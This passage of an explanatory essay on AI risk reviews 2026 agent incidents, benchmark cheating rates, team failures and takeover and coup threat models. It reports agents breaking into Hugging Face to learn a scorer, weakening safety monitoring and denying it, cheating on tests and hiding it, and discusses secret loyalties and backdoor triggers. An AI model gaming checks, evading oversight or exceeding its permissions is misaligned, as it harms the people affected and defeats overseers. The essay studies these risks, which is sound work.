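In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing on a cybersecurity benchmark attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports what outside researchers found when OpenAI let them examine the incident. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to keep isolated found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. 700 of the agents joined the attack, apparently to learn how the benchmark's automatic scorer worked. Some risked failing their own tasks to get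 information for the group. The evaluation problem gives reason to expect this kind of behaviour, but the agents also cooperated in a way nobody had planned.

Fortune reported that OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by mid-October, most of them from May or June. According to ABC News, OpenAI then described two cases in which agents interpreted routine instructions as permission to weaken the company's safety monitoring, and one falsely denied it. Stokel-Walker reported in August that agents built on Anthropic's and OpenAI's models took unauthorised actions online during a British safety evaluation (*Anthropic and OpenAI AI agents showed signs of deception during safety tests*).

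Standardised tests are a better guide to how common such behaviour is than incidents like these, because companies choose which incidents to publish. The safety-testing company Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one agent that had to free up storage space and deleted a large file that another team was still using. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* puts the cheating rate at 0.8 per cent of runs for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and 8.0 per cent for Google's Gemini 4 Neon. Faisal gives 4.1 per cent for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, 50.9 per cent for xAI's Grok 4.7 and 62.8 per cent for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

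With 25 scenarios and five runs of each variant, small differences between models mean little. But cheating rates ranged from under 1 to over 60 per cent, which is too wide a gap to be chance. One of the most capable models cheated least, so greater capability does not inevitably lead to frequent cheating.

Other tests found cheating to be more widespread. The AI Security Institute (AISI) tested five models on cyber tasks, counting any action outside the permitted scope or against the explicit rules as cheating. All five cheated, and most did not admit it when asked (Constantin, 2026, *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*). AISI's AI monitor may have missed some cases, so its rates are lower bounds. Clear rules help but are not sufficient. Kouremetis (2026), in *Every Model Cheats*, gave 22 models a cybersecurity benchmark with and without instructions not to cheat.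 The strictest wording reduced cheating from 33.0 to 8.5 per cent, although four models cheated more when told not to.

A low rate of cheating offers less protection in a large group of agents. If each of 100 agents has an independent 0.8 per cent chance of cheating, the chance that at least one does is 55 per cent, and with 1,000 agents it is almost certain. Other agents may then copy the cheat. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, in which 94 per cent of agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat also cheated. When an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34 per cent still cheated. In networks of 256 agents, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. A supervisor of a collective ASI would therefore need to hide a discovered cheat from the other agents as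 well as reject it.

### When nobody in the team is responsible

Agents in a team can also cause harm without any of them cheating. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared single agents with teams of nine, in which one manager divided the work among eight programmers. One task was to build a program that decides which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95 per cent of cases and keep the average cost below $1,000 per patient.

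No program could meet both the safety requirement and the budget. Of the 100 test patients, 28 had sepsis. Treatment cost $4,000 and discharge $500, so even a program that caught 27 cases and treated nobody unnecessarily would cost an average of $1,445 per patient. A program that kept to the budget could treat at most 14 people, so it would miss at least half of the cases. The experiment therefore measured how agents chose between safety and money.

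Teams of AI agents chose safety less often than single agents did. With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the most capable model tested, teams caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than single agents did. In a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, the same model had the smallest gap of the five models, at 3 points. A developer who tests only single agents therefore cannot predict how a team of them will behave, and a team's good result on one task is weak evidence of how it will do on another.

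Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the difference to diffusion of responsibility, where each member leaves a problem to someone else. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program, and when they noticed that it would harm patients, they more often ignored the problem, explained it away or passed it on. Once the researchers accounted for whether anyone had tested the program, discovered harm and tried to fix it, the average gap across models in the sepsis task shrank from 24 points to 4. These behaviours explained less of the gap in the news task. Diffusion of responsibility was also a problem at the company that ran the *Herald of Free Enterprise*.

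Several obvious remedies did not work reliably, including a group chat and having agents review each other's work, even when the reviewers were told to look for safety problems. The most reliable remedy was to have the manager write a document setting out the safety requirements for the whole system and to make one agent safety lead, with authority to change any part of the program. This combination brought sepsis teams back to about the level of single agents, and also worked best on consulting proposals that raised ethical problems.

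All five models came from Anthropic, and the researchers used the single agent's choice as the standard, which assumes it was sound. A collective ASI could still fail in the same way, because its members would also divide up the work and see only their own parts. A safety lead would help if it could understand the whole system and shared the goals of the people in charge.

### How far these results carry over to ASI

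The specific rates will probably not carry over to an ASI. Developers change their training methods with each model, and the range in Gray Swan's tests indicates how much difference that can make. The causes are more likely to persist, because an ASI would also learn from imperfect scores and its developers would also be tempted to trust a result they could not fully check.

Current agents are also easier to catch. In the cases collected in METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents*, some agents deceived their users, but none effectively disabled the monitoring or erased the evidence, so routine monitoring could have caught all of them. OpenAI's two monitoring cases are a reason not to rely on this for long. The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat* reports AISI's warning that cheating could have worse consequences even if its rate stays constant,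 because more capable models could find more harmful methods that are harder to detect.

The evidence does not show that an ASI would want to escape control. In most of the 2026 cases, the agents seem to have persisted too far with a task that someone had set, and better instructions and training reduce this. But an agent that breaks into another company to improve its score has still done something its operators would have forbidden.

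### The case for optimism

The most direct reason for optimism is that AI can help with supervision. A company can run as many copies of a monitor as it can afford, and the copies can read every line that an agent writes, which human supervisors can't. The whistleblowing at the simulated conference suggests that some agents will report misconduct without being asked. But the monitors must also be trustworthy. A monitor much weaker than the system it watches may miss the problem, while an equally capable one may share its faults or be talked out of objecting. Genewein and colleagues warn that AI referees would need protection against both collusion and persuasion that spreads from agent to agent.

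Supervisors may be able to examine a system's internal activity instead of relying on what it writes. Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread lists a December 2025 project in which researchers trained language models to answer questions about their own activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it works. If the answers are accurate, they could reveal a plan before the system acts on it. In December 2026 Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, prioritised safety work that can produce benefits within 18 months over a full explanation of how networks function. Jack Lindsey's *Interpretability team priorities update* describes tools that turn internal activity into text. These tools are becoming the basis of monitors that Anthropic already runs, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the main defence.

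A translation can also read well and be wrong, and people have no independent way to check it if no human has had the thought being translated. Developers would be tempted to train models until the translations looked harmless. This could produce models with better goals, or models whose bad goals the tool no longer detects.

Another option is to build a system that only answers questions, which Bostrom calls an oracle. An oracle that designed a vaccine would have no bank account or laboratory, and people would decide whether to make the vaccine. This would remove many routes to harm, including most of what went wrong with agents in 2026. But people would still have to check whether the design was safe. Competition would also push companies to connect the oracle to tools and let it carry out its own advice, which takes little extra programming. Oracles are therefore most promising where the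 answers are easy to verify, or where all the main developers accept the same restriction.

People have long directed experts who know far more than they do, as when patients employ surgeons or elected politicians direct generals. They do this by asking for second opinions, judging experts by their results and dismissing those who fail. None of these methods requires understanding the expert's reasoning, so a gap in knowledge alone does not make control impossible.

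People can supervise experts partly because each expert's advantage is narrow. A surgeon knows more than a patient about operations but not about law, and the patient can hire a lawyer. A superintelligence would outperform the people it works for in every field, including choosing and supervising experts, so a useful second opinion would have to come from another AI system. Systems from rival developers might provide one, but copies of the same model would tend to make the same mistakes.

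## What happens if people lose control?

In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that an ASI built with current methods would escape human control and kill everyone. *The Problem*, an essay from their employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives a shorter version of the case. The argument has four premises: an ASI would pursue goals persistently, its goals would not be the ones its developers intended, almost any goal would give it reasons to gain resources and avoid correction, and it would be capable enough to defeat people who opposed it.

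Together these premises imply that an AI would take over. Concluding that humans would go extinct requires a further argument, because a system that had defeated humanity might still have a reason to leave people alive.

### Why almost any goal could lead to conflict

In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to improve themselves, protect themselves, acquire resources and prevent changes to their goals. He called these tendencies drives and expected them to appear "unless explicitly counteracted".

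*The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) makes two claims about the goals of intelligent agents. The orthogonality thesis is that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, meaning a goal an agent values for its own sake. A highly intelligent system could therefore have calculating the digits of pi as its only final goal. The instrumental convergence thesis is that many intelligent agents are likely to seek certain things, such as resources and continued existence, because these help achieve a wide range of final goals.

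The pi calculator shows how this leads to conflict. It could calculate more digits if it had more computers, but it would stop calculating if people switched it off or gave it a new goal. It therefore has a reason to acquire computers and to resist being switched off or changed, even if it doesn't fear death or dislike people.

Giving a superintelligent system a modest goal may not limit the resources it uses. Bostrom imagines a system that has to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it could keep using extra resources to check its count, because every check makes success slightly more certain. He notes that this happens only if the system gives up nothing it values by checking. Developers could therefore try to make it value restraint, but they would have to instil that goal correctly.

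MIRI argues that an ASI would have persistent goals because long tasks require them. Such tasks involve repeated obstacles, and a system that stopped pursuing its goal would fail. The chess program Stockfish changes its tactics whenever an opponent interferes, but keeps playing to win.

However, a collective ASI might have no single aim. Thousands of agents from rival developers could work at cross purposes, as the teams tested in 2026 often did even on shared tasks. Copies of one model may be more unified. Bostrom suggests that software agents, which can duplicate themselves and swap memories, may be better distinguished by their goals than by their bodies. On this view, a million copies with the same final goal could act as one agent, and deleting some would not change what the rest pursued.

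### Would it have the wrong goals?

Developers train AI systems by rewarding behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour during training. MIRI compares this with evolution, which selected people for reproduction but gave them a taste for sugar and fat. That taste led to good nutrition when food was scarce and now leads people to eat junk food. Similarly, a simple AI agent that researchers trained to open chests with keys learned to value the keys themselves, and ignored the chests when keys were plentiful.

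Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, objects that training errors come in degrees. A system that valued green tea slightly too highly would be misaligned but harmless. A system would cause a catastrophe only if it cared far too little about whether it disempowered people, or valued something else enough to outweigh their interests. Thorstad thinks nobody has shown that training errors will be that large.

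Thorstad also doubts that an advanced system would badly misunderstand its instructions. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagined an AI that is told to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives everyone tumours to test its drugs. Thorstad put this plan to GPT-4o, a model from 2024, which rejected it and gave sensible moral reasons.

MIRI replies that a system can pass an ethics test without having the values it describes. The 2026 attack on Hugging Face supports this, because the agents could presumably have explained why breaking into another company is wrong. But the agents broke rules to score well, which is much less extreme than trying to rule the world, so the incident is only weak evidence that training produces goals bad enough to lead to a takeover.

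More testing might not settle the question, since nobody can safely check how a system behaves when it has a real chance to seize power. One commenter on *The Problem* compares this to raising a dragon in a city. Whatever the keepers learn from a harmless young dragon has to work the first time on an adult that could burn the city down. Another commenter replies that a machine built in America usually works in Australia, so a change of conditions doesn't by itself show that safety methods will fail, and critics have to say which change matters.

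The most important change is probably that alignment becomes hard to test, because a system with bad goals could hide them until it was able to take control. Much therefore depends on whether such goals first appear in models too weak to hide them well, when developers could still catch them.

### Would it seek enough power to be dangerous?

An agent might not pursue power even if power would help it. Thorstad says that money is useful for many of his goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness and other people's welfare. Bostrom's thesis is that many agents will probably pursue power because it would help them. The takeover argument depends on the stronger claim that they will pursue it far enough to disempower humanity permanently.

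*Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) defends part of the idea that they would by considering an agent whose goals are completely unknown. Suppose the agent can either accept one fixed outcome or choose later between two others. If each of the three is equally likely to be its favourite, there is a two-thirds chance that choosing later is better. With 99 outcomes to choose from later instead of two, the chance rises to 99 per cent. Almost any goal would therefore give an agent a reason to seek near-absolute power if it had a good chance of gaining it.

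In most choices, it is less clear which option gives a system more power. If it has to choose between more money and a better reputation, for example, the answer depends on its goals. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence contains some truth but may often predict little. Training also matters, because developers do not pick goals at random. Tarsney's result describes a tendency that developers have to overcome through training, and he is unsure how difficult that will be.

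A takeover also has to be worth the risk to the system. Suppose a system could achieve 30 per cent of what it wants by cooperating, and would get everything from a successful takeover and nothing from a failed one. It would have reason to try only if its chance of success were above 30 per cent. People could reduce the danger by making cooperation more rewarding or a takeover less likely to succeed, although a patient system might wait until its chances improved.

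### Could it win?

MIRI suggests thinking of an ASI as, at a minimum, a small nation of brilliant scientists who work around the clock at 10,000 times normal speed. In a week they would do almost 200 years' worth of thinking. Experiments would still slow the ASI down, but MIRI expects it to work like the designers of space probes, who plan carefully and run simulations so they need few real tests.

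The best objection is that people start with nearly all the physical advantages. They have armies, factories and legal authority, and could use other AI systems for defence. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, stress that intelligence alone is not enough. The danger also depends on whether a system can act without approval, what it can access, how long it can keep operating and how good the safeguards are.

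MIRI replies that people will give AI much of its access themselves, because they build AI to change the world. A system already running power grids and laboratories would not have to break into them. It could make itself indispensable first. Defensive AI systems, such as AI monitors, would help only if people could trust them.

Yudkowsky and Soares do not claim to know how a takeover would happen. *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's review of their book, explains that the book's takeover story is only an illustration, and that the smartest entity around would have many options that no human had thought of. This is plausible, but it makes the argument difficult to test, because critics cannot check the steps of a plan that nobody can describe.

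Another review, *IABIED Book Review*, treats the difficulty of alignment as the main point of disagreement. If alignment is easy, an ASI's superior ability is a reason to build it rather than fear it. The other premises matter most if training produces goals that seriously conflict with human welfare.

### Defeat is not the same as extinction

Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish several endpoints that people often confuse. Extinction means that no living human remains. Irreversible collapse means that some people survive but permanently lose the ability to maintain or rebuild a viable civilisation. Permanent disempowerment means that people lose meaningful influence over the long-term future, with no realistic way to regain it. Evidence for one endpoint is not automatically evidence for another. For example, disempowered people might be healthy and rich.

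Disempowerment covers very different lives. A ruling system might use people, ignore them or look after them.

| Endpoint | What happens to people | What would make it likely |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction | Nobody survives | The system wants the space or materials people need, or treats them as a threat |
| Irreversible collapse | Scattered survivors cannot rebuild | A destructive takeover, or continued damage to the environment |
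| Subordination | People live and work on the system's terms | Human labour remains useful |
| Neglect | People manage their own affairs where the system has no use for the land | Indifference, with little competition for resources |
| Benign rule | People live well but cannot change the system's decisions | Real concern for human welfare |

People live all over the world, and some depend little on modern infrastructure, so a disaster that killed billions could still leave survivors. After a war or a pandemic, they could probably begin to recover, but a hostile ASI would still be there after the disaster and could prevent recovery. If it also resisted changes to its goals, as instrumental convergence predicts, people would be unlikely to persuade it to hand back power.

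Under these definitions, people would be permanently disempowered if a superintelligence ruled them benignly and irreversibly, even if everyone were content. Whether that would be a catastrophe depends on how much self-government matters compared with comfort, which cannot be determined by analysing failure modes.

### Would it kill people?

MIRI expects extinction mainly because it thinks an ASI would be indifferent to people. People need air, water, food and land, and an ASI could use the same matter and energy for something else, even if it had no hostility towards them.

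People might also die as a side effect of industrial growth. They use about 20 terawatts of power, while Earth absorbs about 120,000 terawatts of sunlight. If energy use grew as fast as the self-reproducing factories described earlier, by 75 per cent every two years, then after about 31 years industry on Earth would give off as much heat as the planet absorbs from the sun. The planet would become too hot for people well before then. An ASI that cared about human survival could slow this growth or move its factories into space, but an indifferent one would have no reason to do so for people's sake.

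Ryan Greenblatt disagrees that death is nearly certain. In Redwood Research's *Notes on fatalities from AI takeover* (2025), he estimates that if misaligned AI systems seized effectively all power, about half of all people would die on average, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction. His estimates count some changes to a person's mind without consent as death, and include extinction only if it happens within 300 years.

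| Cause of death | Chance that everyone dies | Average share of people who die |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial expansion | 15% | 30% |
| A motive to kill people | 4% | No separate estimate |
| The takeover itself, if expansion does not cause extinction | 5% | 25% |
| All causes | About 25% | About 50% |

Greenblatt estimates that if people lose control, there is a 25 per cent chance of extinction. In the other 75 per cent of cases, about 35 per cent of people die, which brings the expected death toll to about half of all people. Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative, so the figures are most useful for showing which assumptions matter.

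The number of people killed during a takeover depends on how strong the system is. A weak system might kill many people because it could not otherwise be confident of winning, whereas a much stronger one might hardly need to kill anyone. Failed attempts could also kill many people. If the system cared slightly about people, that would do little to prevent these deaths, since killing might determine whether it won.

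### How far would slight concern go?

Greenblatt thinks that once a system had secured power, keeping people alive would probably delay its expansion into space by less than a month and would very likely use less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach. Even a very small concern for human life could therefore be enough for the system to spare them.

A superintelligence would not necessarily spare people just because doing so took few of its resources. Earth receives less than a billionth of the sun's light, so a system that captured all of the sun's energy would give up very little by leaving us our share. Yudkowsky's *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight* compares this with asking Bernard Arnault for $77.18 of his $170 billion, which he could easily afford but would still refuse to give.

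The system would need some reason to give up resources to spare people. Greenblatt suggests that training might leave it with some concern for them. Others with power, such as aliens it met later, might also reward it for sparing people. He includes acausal trade among these possible reasons, a kind of bargain in which parties that never communicate each act on a prediction of what the other will do.

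Greenblatt estimates an 85 per cent chance that the system would be at least slightly motivated to protect people, and a 20 per cent chance that this motivation would not be enough to protect them from industrial expansion. Together these give a 68 per cent chance (0.85 × 0.8) that slight motivation protects people. He raises this to about 75 per cent because the system might care more strongly about people or might not expand quickly.

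A slight motivation could fail because the system treated even a month's delay as a serious loss, or because rival AI systems were racing to expand and any that slowed down would fall behind. The system might also never act on such a minor priority. Human organisations rarely pursue tiny aims unrelated to their main work, even when doing so would take almost no resources.

The estimate depends heavily on the 85 per cent chance of at least slight concern for people. One reader commented that this chance was no more than 10 to 15 per cent, because training that instilled real concern for people would probably have prevented the takeover. With that figure in Greenblatt's calculation, the chance that slight concern protects people falls from 68 per cent to between 8 and 12 per cent. In a comment on *But why would the AI kill us?*, another writer said the chance that a takeover would involve billions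 of deaths was closer to 50 than to 99 per cent.

"Slight" can also be misleading, because a billionth of an enormous total may still be worth a lot to the system. The reader gave an example in which an AI loses one unit of value for each person it kills and gains 1,000 for each star it uses for its own purposes. Killing eight billion people would then be as bad for it as losing eight million stars, so it would accept a small delay to keep them alive. But it would never give people a star if letting them use one were worth only ten units to it.

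If a superintelligence cared slightly about people, they might survive but lose most of their world. Greenblatt points out that it could destroy the biosphere and keep people in a shelter, or store copies of their minds on computers. Preserving Earth would take more resources than keeping people alive, though probably still less than a billionth of what the system had.

### When a selfish system trades and when it takes

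Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, asks whether people could be safe from a superintelligence that did not care about them at all. In his example, the superintelligence tries to make as many paperclips as possible and needs zinc, which people own. It can buy the zinc or steal it.

If people can still punish the ASI, it trades rather than steals as long as the punishment is severe enough and costs people less than the theft would. They might not bother to punish a small theft, so a clever ASI could take a little at a time. Thompson then assumes that the ASI is too strong for any government to punish.

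If several equally strong ASIs control different areas, people may be able to move between them. An ASI that takes everything people produce drives them to its rivals and has less to take later, so it may do better by taking only part. If there is only one ASI, people cannot leave, but they can produce less, and they have little reason to keep producing if they expect to lose all of it.

Thompson therefore compares total theft with a tax that leaves people enough to keep working. The ASI prefers the tax when

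δ(S − s) ≥ S − T

Here S is what the ASI gets by taking everything in the first year, s is what it can take in each later year, and T is the annual tax. The discount factor δ, between 0 and 1, measures how much the ASI values a gain next year compared with the same gain now.

Suppose taking everything brings 100 units of zinc this year and 10 a year afterwards, while the tax brings 40 every year. The ASI prefers the tax if it values next year's zinc more than two thirds as much as this year's. Thompson expects an ASI to be patient, since it can back itself up and has no natural lifespan. Other researchers have proposed designing AI systems to care only about the short term, to stop them seeking power. Thompson warns against this because a short-sighted system that became powerful anyway would have more reason to plunder.

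In his last case, the ASI has only one chance to deal with people, so they produce just enough to live on and offer to make more if the ASI pays in advance. If the ASI is patient enough, it pays, because it cannot steal zinc that nobody has made yet.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome would occur only if people could not punish the ASI and had nowhere else to go, and the ASI was short-sighted. People who avoided this outcome might still not be free, because his reasoning also covers slavery, in which a patient owner would provide food, healthcare and education as long as these increased output.

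### What happens when human labour no longer matters

All of this assumes that the ASI could not get more by replacing people than by taxing them. Suppose that, after taking everything, it could use machines on the same land to get 60 units of zinc a year, while the tax would still bring in only 40. Taking everything would then be better for the ASI in the first year and in every later year, so the more it valued the future, the more it would gain by replacing people.

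Thompson's defence is comparative advantage, the economic principle that two parties can gain from trade even if one is better at everything. An ASI might leave zinc production to people because its computing power is more valuable elsewhere. But as *On comparative advantage and AGI* points out, the principle determines who should do which task, not whether the pay is enough to live on. The ASI would lose by keeping a worker alive if the same land and energy could run machines that produce more. MIRI gives the example of horses, which people replaced with cars instead of continuing to "trade" with them.

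The other protections fail for the same reason. A rival ASI has little reason to attract people whose work it does not need, and people who move cannot take their land with them. Refusing to work does not stop an ASI from covering their fields with solar panels. Thompson suggests people could pay a self-sufficient ASI to limit the damage, but they would need to offer something it wanted and could not take.

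The model is therefore most useful for a period when AI systems are powerful but still depend on people to run mines, chip factories and power stations. People would have bargaining power then, though it would shrink as robots took over the work. For this reason, Bostrom warned against relying on incentives. A system that cooperated to calculate more digits of pi would stop cooperating as soon as it expected to calculate more by destroying humanity.

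An early bargain with an ASI might last longer if it changed what the ASI valued. Thompson suggests that an ASI might accept binding limits on what it takes, so that people have more reason to produce. Bostrom says that an agent could make keeping its promises a final goal and let others verify the change, so that they would be more willing to deal with it. Such a promise could protect people even after their labour had lost its value. But people would have to verify the change while they still had something to offer, and current tools for reading an AI system's internal activity are not reliable enough for that.

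## What happens if a few people control it?

If an ASI obeys its operators, people avoid an AI takeover, but the operators gain more power than anyone has ever had. Most people then have a say only if the operators give them one. According to *Possible Futures* (Borretti, 2026), one ASI that reliably follows its operator's intent leads to a world state, while a few such ASIs lead to power concentration.

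In the past, rulers could not take obedience for granted. In August 1991, hardliners in the Soviet government detained President Gorbachev and sent tanks into Moscow. Officers of an elite security unit refused to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed within three days.

Large undertakings have also needed many willing people. The Manhattan Project employed 130,000 people at its peak and Amazon needs 1.5 million, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours. The more people a plan needs, the harder it is to hide. If each person who knows about a planned coup has a 5 per cent chance of reporting it, a plot with 100 members has less than a 1 per cent chance of staying secret, compared with 86 per cent for a plot with three.

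Dictators need capable subordinates, but a general who is good at winning wars is also well placed to lead a coup. Gunitsky (2026) describes this problem in *Dictators Want to Automate Their Henchmen. Good Luck!* Dictators have usually chosen loyalty over talent and governed badly as a result. Gunitsky and the security expert Bruce Schneier argue that AI could help them avoid this trade-off, either by watching officials more closely, for instance by flagging a change in someone's spending, or by replacing them.

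Elected leaders depend on subordinates too. In *The Unitary Artificial Executive*, Rozenshtein (2025) argues that human limitations constrained earlier expansions of US presidential power, and that AI eliminates those constraints. No president can personally supervise some two million civil servants, but copies of one AI system could. Researcher Rose Hadshar doubts that checks and balances built for human speed will work at AI speed (quoted in Zershaaneh Qureshi's introduction to an interview with her). In the six months a court might spend on a case, an ASI at the threshold described earlier would do about 100,000 person-years of work.

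Rulers have had to consider which orders their soldiers and officials might refuse. The risk of refusal was never a dependable check, since soldiers and officials have carried out most of history's atrocities, but an obedient ASI would remove it.

### How AI could help someone seize power

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, describe the danger as closely related to AI takeover. In both cases people build superhuman AI and it seizes power, but in a coup it does so for the small group that controls it. They identify three risk factors: AI systems loyal to an institution's leader, AI systems with secret loyalties, and exclusive access to the most powerful systems.

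A government could openly make its AI systems loyal to a leader. Militaries want equipment that follows orders, so the government might train the systems to obey the head of state without making an exception for illegal orders. The leader could then use them against parliament or the courts, even without automating the whole army. 80,000 Hours notes that a few battalions have sometimes seized a country by persuading other forces not to intervene.

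A system with a secret loyalty would appear to work for its users while serving someone else. An executive or a foreign agent could add the loyalty during training, and the system could pass it on when it helped to train its successors. Years later, systems that run a ministry or an air force might have the same loyalty.

Testing might not reveal the hidden behaviour. If only a particular sequence of six words from a list of 10,000 triggered it, testers would have 10²⁴ possible sequences to try, which would take about 32 million years at a billion per second. Auditors would therefore have to inspect the training process or the system's internal activity, which they cannot yet read reliably.

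Exclusive access to the best AI systems could help a few people stage a coup, because they could use the systems for hacking, weapons design, persuasion and planning. AI companies already use some models internally before releasing them. A group with a much stronger model than everyone else's could break into other people's military systems and disable or use them.

Davidson and colleagues suggest that someone who wanted to control the world might do best to start with a coup in the country that leads in AI, perhaps the United States, and expand from there.

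Power could also become concentrated without a coup. In a fictional scenario from 80,000 Hours, a company called Apex supplies the AI advisers, economic models and security systems for a government council. When the president tries to block Apex's merger with a rival, the council's models predict economic collapse and the attempt fails. Citizens who ask their own AI advisers hear that the merger serves the national interest. By 2035 the executives of Apex and its former rival could take over openly, but they don't need to.

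### Safeguards against a coup

Davidson and colleagues recommend that developers write and enforce rules against helping with coups, audit their models for secret loyalties, and share their strongest systems with several parties. They want governments to set principles for official use of AI, oversee the leading developers more closely, and buy AI for critical purposes from several independent suppliers.

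A rule that AI must obey the law could restore the check that soldiers once provided by refusing illegal orders. It could perhaps be a stronger check, because soldiers may obey such orders for fear of being executed, and an AI would not. The rule would be hard to apply in a constitutional crisis, when a president and a court each claim that the other is acting illegally. The AI would need instructions for this in advance, and whoever wrote them would greatly influence the outcome.

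Having several suppliers helps only if they are independent. If a coup required control of three independent systems, and a plotter had a 10 per cent chance of compromising each, the chance of success would be 0.1 per cent. If one official could command all three, or all three had copied the same compromised model, the chance would still be about 10 per cent.

Leaders may also remove safeguards that get in their way, so much depends on who enforces them. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of the largest AI companies signed a "morally binding" commitment at the White House. According to Görgen's critical commentary, *The AI "owners" are in and out of control* (2026), the commitment recommends internal controls and leaves audits to the companies' own boards. No public authority receives reports or can impose sanctions. This makes company leaders responsible for safeguards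 that would need to restrain them, among others.

### The Forethought estimate

*Paths to extreme power concentration* (nonplus, 2026) estimates a 23 per cent chance that fewer than 25 people end up controlling the future. It was published in the newsletter of Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. The estimate assumes that superintelligence arrives this century and that AI systems reliably do what the people controlling them intend. If there is an even chance that both assumptions are true, this part of the risk is about 12 per cent.

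Most of the risk involves a head of government. In the two largest routes, either an autocracy overtakes the democracies in AI, or a democratic head of government teams up with a leading AI company. Routes that involve only a company leader add up to about 8 per cent, mainly because a government would probably notice one of its companies growing too powerful and could intervene.

The estimates combine the author's gut feeling with a simple model whose inputs are also gut feelings, about smaller questions. Breaking a question into parts makes the reasoning easier to criticise but does not necessarily make the answer accurate. For example, if a route to power had four steps, each with a 50 per cent chance of success, the whole route would succeed about 6 per cent of the time. At 70 per cent per step, that rises to about 24 per cent. Few people could say with confidence which figure was right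 for an event that has never happened.

The ranking of the routes is probably more reliable than the total, because it is based on the fact that governments, unlike companies, already command armies, police and courts. The ranking could still change if a company gained a long lead before its government noticed.

### What stands in the way

Rival states are the most obvious obstacle to control of the whole world, since they have armies and could threaten to retaliate. How well they could do this depends on how far behind they are in AI. Cotra wrote in June, in *Could a company overpower nations?* (2026), that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had been within a few months of each other in capability. At MacAskill and Moorhouse's rate of 25-fold yearly growth in research effort, a three-month lead gives the leader about 2.2 times its rival's effort. If AI systems made this growth ten times as fast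 by improving their successors, the same lead would give it about 3,000 times its rival's effort.

Companies also depend on a small number of suppliers. Stead and Hobbs report in *Defining Extreme AI-driven Power Concentration* that NVIDIA's chips made up 83 per cent of the AI chip market by value in the first quarter of 2026. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC makes around 90 per cent of the world's most advanced semiconductors, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google control over two-thirds of AI computing capacity. A government could stop an ambitious company by giving orders to a handful of firms. But a government that wanted to stop everyone else could use the same firms, so this dependence does little to stop a president and a company that work together.

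Wide access to good models would make it harder to concentrate power. 80,000 Hours suggests that the leading AI companies might not widen their lead, or that cheaper ways of improving models might let more companies reach the frontier. *AI and democracy* (Page, 2026) describes how citizens could use AI agents to check politicians' statements against the evidence and their earlier statements, which now takes time and expertise. This would help voters while elections still decided who governs. It would help less against a ruler who already commanded an automated army and could stay in power even if citizens knew they were being lied to.

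AI might also be a poor tool for dictators because of inherent weaknesses, as Anastasopoulos and Lian (2026) argue in *The Limits of Authoritarian AI*. One plausible weakness is that frightened people hide their opinions, so a monitoring system learns from misleading data. This is a serious problem for today's systems but may be a smaller one for an ASI, which could compare what people say with what they buy, whom they meet and where they go.

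Dissent inside the organisation could stop a plot to seize power until AI replaced the staff. Engineers would have to train the disloyal system, security teams would have to overlook it, and officers would have to accept it. Any of them could go to a newspaper. As 80,000 Hours points out, most powerful people have reason to oppose a plot that would leave them with nothing. These obstacles weaken with every job that AI takes over, so a plotter might wait.

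A ruler who replaced every minister with AI would still have to trust the AI. Gunitsky retells a Stanisław Lem story in which a suspicious robot king kills his court and extends his own body through the whole capital so that nobody is left to betray him. When he falls asleep, his dreams begin to conspire against him. A cautious dictator might hesitate to depend on an AI whose loyalty he cannot judge. A dictator who relied on it anyway could turn a human coup into an AI takeover.

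### Could a single power keep the peace?

Some concentration of power might be worth having. A singleton, meaning a single authority with control over the whole world, could prevent wars between states and stop anyone from building a dangerous weapon. If the risk of a civilisation-ending war were 1 per cent a year, the chance of one within a century would be 63 per cent. Someone who believed the risk was that high could reasonably accept a considerable risk of bad government in exchange for lasting peace.

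In the more attractive, constitutional version of this proposal, a group of states could run an ASI jointly, require a large majority for any major action, and limit its work to preventing attacks. National governments would keep control of everything else. The ASI could refuse orders outside its mandate, so the people in charge would not be free to rewrite the rules.

This requires people to verify that the system would refuse, which they cannot yet do reliably. A constitution normally works because courts, voters or rival politicians can act against someone who breaks it. If only the ASI could stop its operators, any flaw in its training would also be a flaw in the constitution. Benevolent personal rule has a worse version of this problem, because people would have to trust both the ruler's intentions now and their character after decades of unchecked power.

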